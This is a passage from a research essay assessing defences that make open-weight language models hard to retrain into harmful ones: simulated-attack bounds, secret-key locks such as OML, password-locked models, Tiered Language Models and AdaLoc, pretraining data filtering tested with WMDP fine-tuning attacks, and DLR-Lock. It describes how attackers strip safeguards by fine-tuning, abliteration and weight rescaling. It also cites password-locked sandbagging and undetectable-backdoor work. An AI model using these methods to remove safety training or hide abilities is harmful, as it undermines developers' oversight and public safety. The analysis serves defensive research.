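Its mathematics helps to explain why longer simulations are useful but not sufficient. The developer needs to know which change to the released weights would make the model safest after the real attack, and can only estimate this from the simulated one. Let *T*_train be the number of simulated steps and *T*_test the number in the real attack. If the simulation is no longer than the real attack and uses the same data, the relative error in the developer's gradient is at most about

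η × [*M*₋ × *T*_test + *M*₊ × *G* × (*T*_test − *T*_train)]

where η is the size of each step, *M*₋ and *M*₊ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and *G* limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. Longer simulations shrink the second part. The first part grows with the length of the real attack, whatever the developer does. This is only an upper limit, so the actual error may be smaller, but it gives no assurance against someone who trains for much longer than expected. In the experiments, most of the benefit came from increasing the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps, and further increases helped less.

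### The advantage of choosing second

A developer and an attacker who both have the weights could in principle run the same calculations, but the developer acts first. The developer chooses and publishes one set of weights, and the attacker then studies them and chooses a method and a training budget.

Let *S* be the set of attacks that the developer simulates, *A* the set that outsiders can carry out, and *H* the harmfulness of the result. The developer looks for weights that

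minimise max *H*(*a*(θ)), over all attacks *a* in *S*

The attacker looks for the attack in *A* with the largest *H*. If *A* contains all of *S* and more, the attacker's best result is at least as harmful as the worst one the developer planned for. The developer can add attacks to *S*, as ART and PATCHER do, but each one takes computing time, and the attacker needs only one that the developer left out.

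Zloczower and colleagues point out that the developer can't solve this by training for longer than the attacker, because the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the result. A durable defence has to withstand more training than its developer used to build and test it.

Even though attackers choose their method after the defence is fixed, those who don't know which method will work have to search, and running the 40 trials in TamperBench on a very large model would be expensive. The developer can also run a similar search before release and keep the weights private if the defence fails.

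### What repeated failure is evidence of

None of these experiments directly tests the equal-powers claim, because none gave one team an input that the other lacked. The failures support a more practical conclusion, that developers do not yet have a reliable way to make retraining expensive for outsiders just by choosing which weights to release.

These results could simply reflect immature methods. The defences are only a few years old, and most tests used small models. The fifteen defences are also not independent attempts, since they reduce to four templates and several use nearly the same loss. PATCHER's results show that methods can still improve.

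In some cases, attackers needed only more training to succeed. In others, they searched for better settings, edited the weights without training, or rescaled them before training. These attacks have seriously weakened defences from all four templates, including the second, which Zloczower and colleagues left out. When Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned a RepNoise model, it answered 75.8 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 76.6 per cent for the undefended model. A small adjustment to one of these templates is unlikely to solve the problem.

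Research on adversarial examples followed a similar course. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs. The next year, they and Anish Athalye showed that several defences had only obscured the gradients that attackers normally followed, and that attackers who found another way to search could still fool the models. SEAM seems to have failed against abliteration in much the same way.

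Researchers in that field also developed better tests. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended doubling the number of steps in an attack and checking that it doesn't become more successful. They saw few realistic situations where an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues applied the same check to fine-tuning, and most of the defences they tested failed it.

Adversarial training, which PATCHER adapts, made image classifiers more robust. But researchers usually assumed that the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, because a person might notice a larger change. This limited the changes the defender had to prepare for. Someone with a copy of the weights can change them by any amount, as long as the model still works afterwards, so the success with images may not carry over.

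The history of adversarial examples is therefore a good reason to distrust a new defence until other people have attacked it, but it can't show that every possible defence will fail. It also provides little evidence about defences that depend on a secret, because none of the defences in these tests gave the developer a key that would make retraining easier for it than for anyone else.

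## Experiments in which the owner keeps a secret key

A secret is the strongest candidate for a lasting advantage a developer can keep. Outsiders can rent more computing power and collect more data, but a well-chosen secret can stay out of reach however much they spend. If two people have copies of the same encrypted file and only one has the 128-bit key, that person can open it at once. The other could try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, but this would take about ten trillion years on a machine that tried a billion billion keys every second.

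Encrypted weights are useless to anyone without the key, but the developer of an open-weight model wants everyone to be able to run it. Researchers have tried several ways to resolve this conflict, most of which reduce either security or openness.

### Checks that an outsider can delete

The simplest approach is to put a check in front of the model. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, describe a wrapper that takes a question *x* and a permission *p*:

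output = *M*(*x*) if *p* is a valid signature for *x*, and nothing otherwise

A valid signature requires the owner's secret key, but an outsider who has the files can delete the line that checks the signature and run the model, *M*, directly. This works even if the cryptography is unbreakable, because the model itself isn't encrypted.

A more elaborate check can have the same weakness. In *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, Khan (2025) added a program to two small language models. The models work normally with the right key, but without it the program scrambles their internal numbers just before they produce the next token. On one model, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was about 31 with the key and more than a million without it. But Khan assumes that nobody can bypass or remove the program. A company can ensure this on its own servers, but not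 on a stranger's computer.

In a true lock, the outsider lacks something that the calculation needs, so deleting everything connected with the key leaves a model that doesn't work.

### Password-locked models

A developer can also train the check into the weights, so there is no separate program to delete. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this to study whether fine-tuning can reveal abilities hidden from a model's testers. They trained models with about seven billion weights to perform at full ability when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

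Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information.

Training on examples from one subject also unlocked the model's abilities in others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password. When Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of examples, they still recovered most of the ability to write and criticise programs. Reinforcement learning worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

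The password stayed secret throughout. The outsider didn't have to guess it, because the ability was already in the weights and a little training was enough to make the model use that ability all the time.

Locking a model from the start of its training made it somewhat harder to unlock. In a test with very small models, those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues were not trying to build a secure lock, and they note that a developer who wanted one could add a defence against fine-tuning. The obvious candidates would be the defences in the previous sections, which have the weaknesses described there.

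Moving the key out of the prompt may not solve the problem. In *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026), the key is a list of numbers that alters the model's internal calculations. With ordinary training, the model may learn to ignore the key. One image classifier was right 90.4 per cent of the time with a correct key and 90.1 per cent with a wrong one. Extra training to reject wrong keys widened the gap, but Yan concedes that the method does not withstand an attacker who has the weights and a small amount of labelled data.

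### Tiered Language Models

A stronger design hides the ability in the arrangement of the weights. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls this a Tiered Language Model. The developer publishes every weight, and anyone can run the model as published. The key is a list of weights to swap, and swapping them produces a different model from the same numbers.

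Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by *a* and adds *b*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5. An input of 3 gives 11. If someone swaps the two weights, the same input gives 17, even though the model still contains the same two numbers. In a Tiered Language Model, each swap exchanges a small group of weights in one layer with a matching group in another, and the swaps involve about 5 per cent of the weights.

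A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5 per cent of the weights in Qwen3-8B, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 74.7 to 50.8 per cent. The developer therefore has to choose the key before training and then train in two stages.

The first stage is joint pretraining on public text. The developer runs the model in both arrangements, public and keyed, and calculates a gradient for each. Let *S* be the 5 per cent of weights that the key moves, and *R* the rest. The two groups follow different gradients:

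gradient for *S* = gradient of the keyed loss

gradient for *R* = ½ × gradient of the public loss + ½ × gradient of the keyed loss

The public model has no influence over *S*, so it learns to rely mainly on *R*. By the end of this stage, both arrangements are competent language models, and the public one should still work if *S* changes later.

The second stage is private fine-tuning. The developer freezes *R* and trains only *S*, in the keyed arrangement, on the material it wants to reserve. The training minimises

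ℒ_private + β × (change in the public model's predictions)

where ℒ_private is the keyed model's loss on the private material. The second term discourages any change in how the public model handles ordinary text, and β sets how much this counts.

The method requires fairly little extra computation. The developer can run the keyed arrangement on only one pretraining step in twenty, which adds about 5 per cent. In a test with the 180-million-weight model, the public version needed about 6 per cent more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

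El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights. They fine-tuned the larger one on Spanish text, and its predictions of Spanish improved steadily with the key but not without it. They also trained it to follow instructions. A judge model rated its answers above those of a reference model more than 85 per cent of the time when it had the key, and about 15 per cent of the time when it didn't. The smaller model learned facts about 400 invented people, including their professions and salaries. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

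### Attacks on the tiered models

El Feghali and colleagues then tested whether an outsider could extract the facts about the invented people from the 180-million-weight model. In one test, the outsider had half the biographies but no key, and trained all the weights of the public model on that half. Even after 100 passes through the data, the model recalled nothing about the other people. Models that had never been trained on any of the biographies gave the same result after the same training.

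This is a much better result than for password-locked models, but the facts were unusually easy to protect. One person's salary gives no clue to another's, so the attacker could succeed only by finding the stored facts. By contrast, some examples of a skill can teach the rest, so an outsider could train the public model on Spanish text to teach it Spanish, even if they couldn't reach the hidden version. The test didn't measure whether hidden skills make such training faster.

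In another test, the attacker knew part of the key. Recall stayed near zero until they had more than 90 per cent of the correct swaps, and then rose steeply.

There are also far too many possible keys to try. The smaller model's key makes 880 swaps and takes about 48,000 bits to specify. But a large number of keys does not make a lock secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve such ciphers as puzzles, because a partly correct solution gives clues to the rest. The partial-key test suggests that recall gives few such clues, but the model's loss, a more sensitive measure, was not reported. If each correct swap lowered the loss slightly, an attacker with a sample of the private text could look for the swaps one at a time.

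The released weights contain some clues to the key. After private fine-tuning, many of the weights that the key moves were smaller than their neighbours. A simple search based on size identified them with an F1 score of about 0.54, where 1 would mean finding them all with no false alarms. The search assumed the attacker knew how many weights the key moved, and it did not show which ones to swap with which. El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof of security, and they say they did not try attacks such as structured searches for the key or analysis of the model's internal activity.

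### Key-controlled fine-tuning

A developer can withhold some of the weights instead of hiding anything in the ones it releases. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdaLoc, which uses the missing weights as the key. The developer ranks the parts of each layer by the total size of their weights and replaces the weights in the top 5 per cent of parts with zeros in the copy it distributes. Anyone with the key can restore the original values.

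To adapt the model to a new task, the developer trains only the key and leaves the other 95 per cent of the weights unchanged. Authorised users then need only the new key, and the distributed copy stays locked. This comes closer to a key that controls retraining than a Tiered Language Model does.

Wang and colleagues tested AdaLoc on image classifiers such as ResNet-152 and text classifiers such as BERT. They did not test it on models that generate text, and they warn that the important weights in such models may be less concentrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, ResNet-152 was right 88.9 per cent of the time with the key and 1.0 per cent without it, the same as guessing. Three earlier locks mostly stopped working after the model was updated, leaving accuracy without the key between 76 and 87 per cent.

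They also simulated an attacker who fine-tuned the locked model on up to 20 per cent of the data. The attacker's highest accuracy was 28.3 per cent on pictures of clothing, 26.6 per cent on a ten-category set of photographs and 6.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. These figures overstate the protection because the image classifiers began as publicly available models, and an attacker with that much data would probably do better to fine-tune the public original than the locked copy. That option would not exist if the developer had trained the model from scratch and never released it.

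AdaLoc also makes the distributed copy useless to anyone without the key. This gives the developer an advantage, but the claim that anyone holding open weights can in principle do whatever the developer can does not cover AdaLoc or other partly open releases.

### OML and the meaning of "open-weight"

Cheng and colleagues want outsiders to be able to run a model on their own machines while its owner controls each use. They call this OML, for "open-access, monetizable, and loyal". Before asking the model a question, the user sends the owner a short code calculated from the question. If the owner approves, it returns a permission that works only for that question. The model is supposed to answer well with the permission and poorly without it.

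To prevent outsiders from deleting the check, the owner has to make it inseparable from the rest of the calculation. Cheng (2025), in slides also titled *OML*, describes the idea as splitting a model into a large public part and a small amount of "critical compute" that the owner keeps. There are several ways to attempt this:

- **Software obfuscation** rewrites the program so that the check is hard to find. It costs almost nothing to run, but a skilled attacker may still be able to undo it.
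- **Secure hardware** decrypts and runs the model inside a protected part of a chip. The owner has to trust the chip's manufacturer.
- **Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer calculate with encrypted weights without decrypting them. Only the owner can decrypt the answer. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times, so an answer that normally takes a second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

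OML 1.0, the version that has been built, does none of this. Like the protocol in *Training AI to be Loyal*, it relies on hidden fingerprints and a deposit. If a company fails to report a share α of its queries, the chance that *n* fingerprint checks all miss the violation is (1 − α)ⁿ. With a tenth of queries unreported and 50 checks, that is about 0.5 per cent. But inspectors can check only services they can reach, so someone who runs the model in private is unlikely to be caught.

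Even a perfect check would have a limit, because every approved answer helps an outsider to train a replacement. Cheng and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, an outsider can imitate the model to within an error ε after collecting about

*N* = *C* × (*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε²

approved answers. Here *d* measures the complexity of the model, δ is the chance of failure and *C* is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. The owner therefore has to limit how many questions it approves.

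A model like this is not open-weight in the usual sense. Cheng says so, defining the "open" in OML as "open-access" instead of "open-weight". Outsiders hold a file, but they need the owner's permission to get a useful answer from it, and the owner could stop giving permission at any time. With homomorphic encryption, they can't read the weights either. An ideal OML model would be somewhere between an open-weight model and a hosted one. Users could keep their questions private and run most of the calculation themselves, but they would lack the independence that attracts many of them to open weights.

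### Reserving an ability and preventing a change

These schemes differ in what they let outsiders do with the files they receive.

| Scheme | Can outsiders use the model without the key? | Can they retrain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models | Yes, at reduced ability | Yes, and this can restore the hidden ability |
| Tiered Language Models | Yes | Yes, much like an ordinary model |
| AdaLoc | No | Only with poor results in the tests so far |
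| OML with encrypted weights | No | Not usefully, because only the owner can decrypt the results |

The schemes that obstruct retraining also stop outsiders from using the model. Tiered Language Models leave the public model usable, but the key doesn't protect it from retraining. In the test with half of the biographies, the tiered model learned the new facts about as quickly as an ordinary model. An outsider could also train it to be dishonest or to answer dangerous questions, even if they never find what the developer hid.

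Encryption works well to protect something only the developer has, such as a private database or a rare skill. But someone who wants to change a model's character brings their own examples of the character they want, so they may not need any information that the developer could withhold.

Hidden behaviour also makes a model harder to trust, because outsiders can't inspect what a key would unlock. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so that no efficient test of the classifier's answers will find it.

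### What a key to a model's character would have to do

A developer could use a Tiered Language Model to store a second character that appears only with the key, but outsiders could still train the public character into a different one.

A key that reserved for the developer the power to change the public character would have to meet stricter conditions. Everyone would have to be able to run the model without the key, and the developer would have to be able to use it to correct the character at a reasonable cost. Any affordable attempt to change the character without the key, including editing the weights without training, would have to fail or ruin the model. Ideally, harmless fine-tuning would still work.

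None of these experiments tested such a key, but cryptography suggests what one might look like. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that people can run it but learn as little as possible about how it works. Cheng and colleagues prove that if it could be applied to AI models, it would make a secure form of OML possible. A developer might similarly publish an obfuscated model that anyone could run but that could be changed only with the developer's signature. No known method is efficient enough to do this for a large language model.

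Outsiders could distill even that model. OML's owner can limit how many answers an outsider collects, but anyone can collect unlimited answers from a model they can run freely. At best, the key would make changing the character about as hard as distilling the model.

### If the key leaks

A Tiered Language Model's key would be hard to replace after a leak, whereas Kerckhoffs's principle calls for keys that are easy to change. The key is about six kilobytes for the smaller model and an estimated 266 kilobytes for one with 100 billion weights, so a single message could make it public. Anyone who already had the weights could then use the hidden ability. The developer could train a new model with a new key, but would have to repeat the joint pretraining, and the old copies would stay unlocked.

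The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have the key. If each of 100 users has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63 per cent. El Feghali and colleagues also trained a model with three keys for different levels of access, which would limit the damage if only a lower-level key leaked.

Wang and colleagues suggest storing AdaLoc's key in secure hardware and changing it with each update, so that an old key does not unlock the new version. But the old key would still unlock the old version, since the other 95 per cent of the weights never change. The researchers leave withdrawing a leaked key to future work.

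A key for correcting a model's character would be easier to protect in one respect than a key that unlocks a hidden ability. Users need the unlocking key, but only the developer needs the correction key, so it could stay on the developer's own machines. If it leaked, outsiders could change the character of any released copy as easily as the developer could. If the developer lost the only copy of the key, correcting a flaw in the locked model would be as hard for the developer as for anyone else.

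## Experiments that withhold training data

A developer can also remove a subject from the text a model is trained on, so that the released weights never contain that knowledge. RepNoise, TAR and most unlearning methods instead try to suppress knowledge a model already has.

Suppose a model's training data included the boiling point of a certain compound, 412 degrees, and its developer later trained it to answer "I don't know" when asked. The number may still be in the weights, and a little training on unrelated questions can bring it back. If the number was never in the training data, further training can make the model answer confidently, but its answer will be a guess. To get the right answer, an outsider needs the missing information as well as the weights, and has to add it to the training data or the prompt.

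### How Deep Ignorance filtered the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried withholding text about biology related to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mix that included scientific papers. They used unfiltered text for one model and filtered versions for the others.

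The filter's first stage used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had picked out of papers on the hazardous subjects. About 92 per cent of the web documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The "strong filter" discarded the rest. In a trial, the list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. With the "weak filter", a small classifier therefore reviewed the flagged documents in the final 50 billion tokens and restored about half of them. Even using the classifier throughout would have added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

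O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP, but many of its biology questions can be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer choices alone. The researchers removed those 405. They also ran a harder version, in which the model rated each possible answer separately without seeing the alternatives. Random guessing scores about 25 per cent on both versions.

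| Test (scores in per cent) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, alternatives hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the alternative answers were hidden. Filtering had little effect on general ability, although these models were weak by current standards and the tests might have missed some damage.

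### Fine-tuning the filtered models

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the hazardous subjects. The longest attacks ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two chips. For comparison, they attacked models protected by circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal representations of hazardous text. They report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the earlier methods.

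A test with harmless data gives better evidence that the knowledge was missing rather than suppressed. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise. Qi and colleagues had used a similar test to show that RepNoise and TAR left much of the knowledge in place.

The filtered models could still use information given to them in the prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of hazardous papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and put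 the information in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could find much of the missing information, though its user could also find it without the model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would make the true facts harder to learn. The method worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

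### A filtered model that passed the test in 126 steps

Rosati and colleagues got a very different result in February 2026, when they included the strongly filtered model in their work on SpecDef. At the highest training speed they tried, the model's score on WMDP biology rose from 40.8 to 61.8 per cent in about 126 steps.

The main difference was the training data. O'Brien and colleagues used research papers, while Rosati and colleagues trained the model on 1,020 of WMDP's own questions and answers and tested it on the other 255. The 126 training steps used six questions each, or about 750 in total. The model may have learned facts that helped with related questions, or it may have learned what a correct WMDP answer tends to look like. The second explanation is plausible because the test still included questions that a model could answer from the options alone. Familiarity with multiple-choice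 tests in general probably matters less, because when O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model on nearly 99,000 questions about other subjects, its score on the harder-to-guess biology questions rose by only two percentage points.

Training speed mattered too. At the next lower speed, the filtered model reached only 47.6 per cent after 510 steps. O'Brien and colleagues used a speed between these two, so a faster attack with their papers might have achieved more.

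Rosati and colleagues also stopped each run once the score passed 60 per cent. With 255 questions, chance alone typically moves a score by about three points, so this rule tends to end a run when chance has raised the score. It therefore measures how soon a model first reaches the target rather than how much the model has reliably learned.

The February result shows that someone with a few hundred suitable questions and answers can quickly train a filtered model to pass this test, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that training on a large collection of papers restores the knowledge much more slowly. Neither experiment measured whether the retrained model could help with laboratory work. Also, a person who can write hundreds of correct answers about a hazardous subject already knows a good deal about it.

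Even in the February test, filtering lasted longest of the existing defences. At the same training speed, nine others failed after an average of 20 to 66 steps. But those defences protected versions of Llama, a stronger model to begin with, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering.

### Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models directly

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues made the missing comparison by training the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* on 1,173 WMDP questions for 293 steps and testing them on another 100. The unfiltered model averaged 60.0 per cent and the strongly filtered one 45.3 per cent.

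They then applied the rescaling trick from the two-weight network to the filtered model, which learned faster as a result and reached 54.0 per cent. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction slowed its learning, and it finished at 42.7 per cent, below the original filtered model.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights were written. Their experiment shows that part of the gap depended on this, but not that filtering had no effect. They did not report trying to speed up the unfiltered model, as an attacker comparing the two would do. They also used plain gradient descent, which is especially sensitive to rescaling, and trained on quiz questions again. The remaining six-point gap is too small to settle the matter with only 100 test questions.

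Their mathematical argument is stronger. Suppose a model outputs *a* times its input, the input is always 1 or −1, and the correct output is the same as the input. If *a* = 0, the model always outputs 0, so it contains no information about the right answer. Its loss is ½(*a* − 1)², and the gradient at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore raises *a* to 1, which makes every output correct. Since a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in one step, removing knowledge does not by itself guarantee slow relearning. The researchers accept that filtering may still be useful without such a guarantee.

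This model learns so fast because a single example reveals the whole rule. Unrelated facts, such as the salaries of the invented people in the Tiered Language Model experiment, have to be supplied one by one. Real biology is somewhere in between, since some facts help a model work out others.

### Filtering medicine as a substitute

Other researchers have studied filtering with ordinary medical knowledge, which small models can learn and which is safe to test. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. This can remove a medical sentence from an otherwise unrelated article and keep the rest. On medical text, their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered whole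 documents, the equivalent was about one thirtieth of the compute. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

Even when filtering has a large effect on pretraining, fine-tuning may still need little data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much medical text an outsider would need to make a filtered model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. In models with about one billion weights, 100,000 tokens were enough after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. At the average length of the papers in *Deep Ignorance*, that is roughly 16 and 37 papers.

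Glarou and Jaggi's method combines document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the developer takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents it removed. This raised the amount of text needed to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as much as with document filtering alone. In their smallest models, with 113 million weights, the increase was only threefold, so the method may work better at larger scales. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 335 papers, or 0.01 per cent of the text used in pretraining.

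These amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning well past the point where the models predicted medical papers normally. The model with active suppression still did worse on medical questions than the one with document filtering alone, but by then it was no better protected than the one with token filtering.

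### Who has the missing data

When biology documents are filtered out of a model's training data, neither the developer nor an outsider can get the missing knowledge from the released weights. The developer also has no special way to put that knowledge back. It is better placed than an outsider only if it kept the removed documents or a separate model trained on them. The claim that anyone holding the weights can do what the developer can allows for this advantage in data, and an outsider who obtained the same documents could do the same training.

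O'Brien and colleagues kept very little of this advantage. They did not publish the documents they had removed, but the web text came from a public collection, so someone else could recover similar documents by filtering it again. They also released the unfiltered model so that others could compare it with the filtered ones. Anyone who wanted its knowledge of biology could download it instead of retraining a filtered model.

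A commercial developer could keep its unfiltered model private, but it would have to pay for the extra training. One full training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU-hours, while the fine-tuning attack took about 34, so computing power is unlikely to be an outsider's main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more, and they expect good training data to be harder to obtain. WMDP and its accompanying collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and gathering truly dangerous information might take rarer expertise.

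How long the developer's advantage lasts depends on where else the information exists. If the developer withholds published papers from training, outsiders only have to collect them again. Withholding unpublished laboratory results could preserve the advantage for longer, until someone leaks them or repeats the experiments, but nobody can rediscover a random key by studying the world.

### Whether filtering could protect a character

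The closest evidence on character comes from work on toxic text. Earlier researchers removed toxic and other harmful material from training data, then gave the models safety training. These models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt.

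They hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for what they call propensities. Their examples of propensities include toxicity, willingness to go along with harmful requests and "aligning with a particular set of principles", which is close to what Forethought means by character. Their experiments did not test whether filtering could stop outsiders from changing a trait such as honesty.

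Withholding training data seems unlikely to stop someone who holds the weights from training a model to take on a harmful character, though this is an inference and not an experimental result. Novels, news reports, court records and history books describe liars, bullies and fanatics, along with people who resist them. A developer that removed all of this would lose much of what a model needs to understand people, including to recognise a deceptive request. An outsider could also easily replace the missing examples. Maiya and colleagues needed only about ten statements describing each character, because a larger model wrote the training examples from them.

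Withholding the examples that trained the good character might make it harder to copy exactly, but not harder to replace.

Filtering could still limit the damage that a model with a bad character can do. An outsider might easily train a model to help with any request, but if the developer had removed hazardous biology from its training data, the outsider would have to supply that knowledge.

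## Experiments that raise the computing cost of retraining

A developer can't limit how many chips outsiders rent, but it may be able to release a model that takes more of them to retrain. DLR-Lock, which Apple researchers published in May 2026, tries to do this by exploiting the fact that training a model takes much more memory than running it.

### Why training needs more memory

In the earlier two-weight network, with *W*₁ = 2, *W*₂ = 3 and an input of 1, the first weight gives 2 and the second turns that into 6. Someone who only wants the answer can discard the 2 once they have the 6, but training the network to output 9 requires keeping it, because the gradient on *W*₂ is 2 × (6 − 9) × 2 = −12, where the final factor of 2 is the intermediate value. Training software calculates gradients by working back from the output to the input, which is called the backward pass. It normally stores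 the intermediate values for every layer and every token until the backward pass reaches them.

Besides the weights, training software stores a gradient for each weight and, with the Adam optimizer, two running averages. *MegaTrain* (2026) puts the minimum at 12 bytes per weight, including two for the weight itself. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs at least 840 gigabytes for training, not counting intermediate values, compared with 140 gigabytes to hold the weights. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that full fine-tuning needs six to eight times as much memory as running the model.

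LoRA needs few gradients and averages because it trains few weights. But it saves much less memory on intermediate values, as *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (2025) points out, because the backward pass still goes through the frozen layers. Someone short of memory can discard most of these values and recalculate them later. Recalculating each one once adds about a third to the arithmetic in a training step.

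### How DLR-Lock works

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Sakamoto and colleagues replace every MLP block with a long chain of thin layers that has about the same number of weights and gives nearly the same output. One step in the chain is

*h*ᵢ₊₁ = *h*ᵢ + αᵢ*U*ᵢσ(*V*ᵢ norm(*h*ᵢ))

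Here *h*ᵢ is the token's representation after *i* steps. The norm operation rescales it to a standard size, *V*ᵢ compresses it to a few numbers, σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and *U*ᵢ expands the result back to full length. The number αᵢ sets how much the step adds.

In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, a representation has 1,024 numbers and *V*ᵢ compresses it to 32. The weights of one MLP block are enough for a chain of 141 steps. Someone running the model can discard each step after computing the next, but someone training it has to keep about 1,056 numbers per step for each token. This is true even if they freeze the chain, because the gradient of the norm operation depends on its full input. Across the model's 28 blocks, that makes about 4.2 million numbers per token. In a training step on 8,192 tokens, at two bytes per number, these numbers alone would take up about 68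 gigabytes of memory on an 80-gigabyte chip.

The developer builds the chains by distillation, in two phases. In the first, it trains each chain separately to reproduce the output of the block that chain will replace. Small errors add up across the 28 blocks, and after this phase the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen from 21.5 to 182. In the second phase, the developer trains all the chains together so that the whole model's predictions match the original's. This lowered perplexity to 23.4, and tripling the length of the second phase lowered it to 21.5. The second phase takes a lot of computation because the developer, like an attacker, has to run the backward pass through the locked model.

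### The proof and its main gap

Sakamoto and colleagues prove that the locking factor satisfies κ = Ω(*d*/*r*), where *d* is the length of a representation and *r* is how many numbers *V*ᵢ compresses it to. This means that κ is at least some constant times *d*/*r*, but the proof does not give the constant.

The argument compares memory per token. Training an ordinary block of width *w* means storing a small multiple of *w* numbers, while a chain of *L* steps needs a small multiple of *d* × *L*. Keeping the number of weights the same fixes *L* at about 3*w*/2*r*. Leaving constants aside, memory therefore grows by a factor of

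*dL*/*w* ≈ 3*d*/2*r*

For Qwen3-0.6B, this is 3 × 1,024 / 64 = 48. A chip could then hold about 1/48 as many tokens at a time. If its speed falls in proportion, the job takes 48 times as many GPU-hours.

The proof assumes that MLP blocks take up most of the memory and that both models need the same amount of training text. Its main gap is the assumption that the outsider stores every intermediate value, because training software has a standard feature that recalculates them instead. When Sakamoto and colleagues used that feature, the locked model needed 31.8 gigabytes of memory, less than the original's 37.6. The lock then increases the outsider's training time instead of memory use, and only experiments can show by how much.

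### Results on six models

The researchers locked three sizes of Qwen3 and three models they had pretrained themselves. They fine-tuned all but the largest Qwen3 on Wikipedia text. The locked models never matched the best results of the unlocked ones, so the table shows how much more computing each locked model needed than its unlocked version to reach the locked model's best result.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU), before and after locking | Extra computation | Extra GPU-hours, unoptimised software |
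|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.3 → 36.8 | 6.4 times | 109 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4 → 48.5 | 13.3 times | 189 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 → 58.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Own 0.6B | 24.8 → 23.1 | 3.3 times | 62 times |
| Own 1.7B | 24.7 → 24.2 | 4.2 times | 48 times |
| Own 8B | 24.7 → 24.4 | 3.1 times | 40 times |

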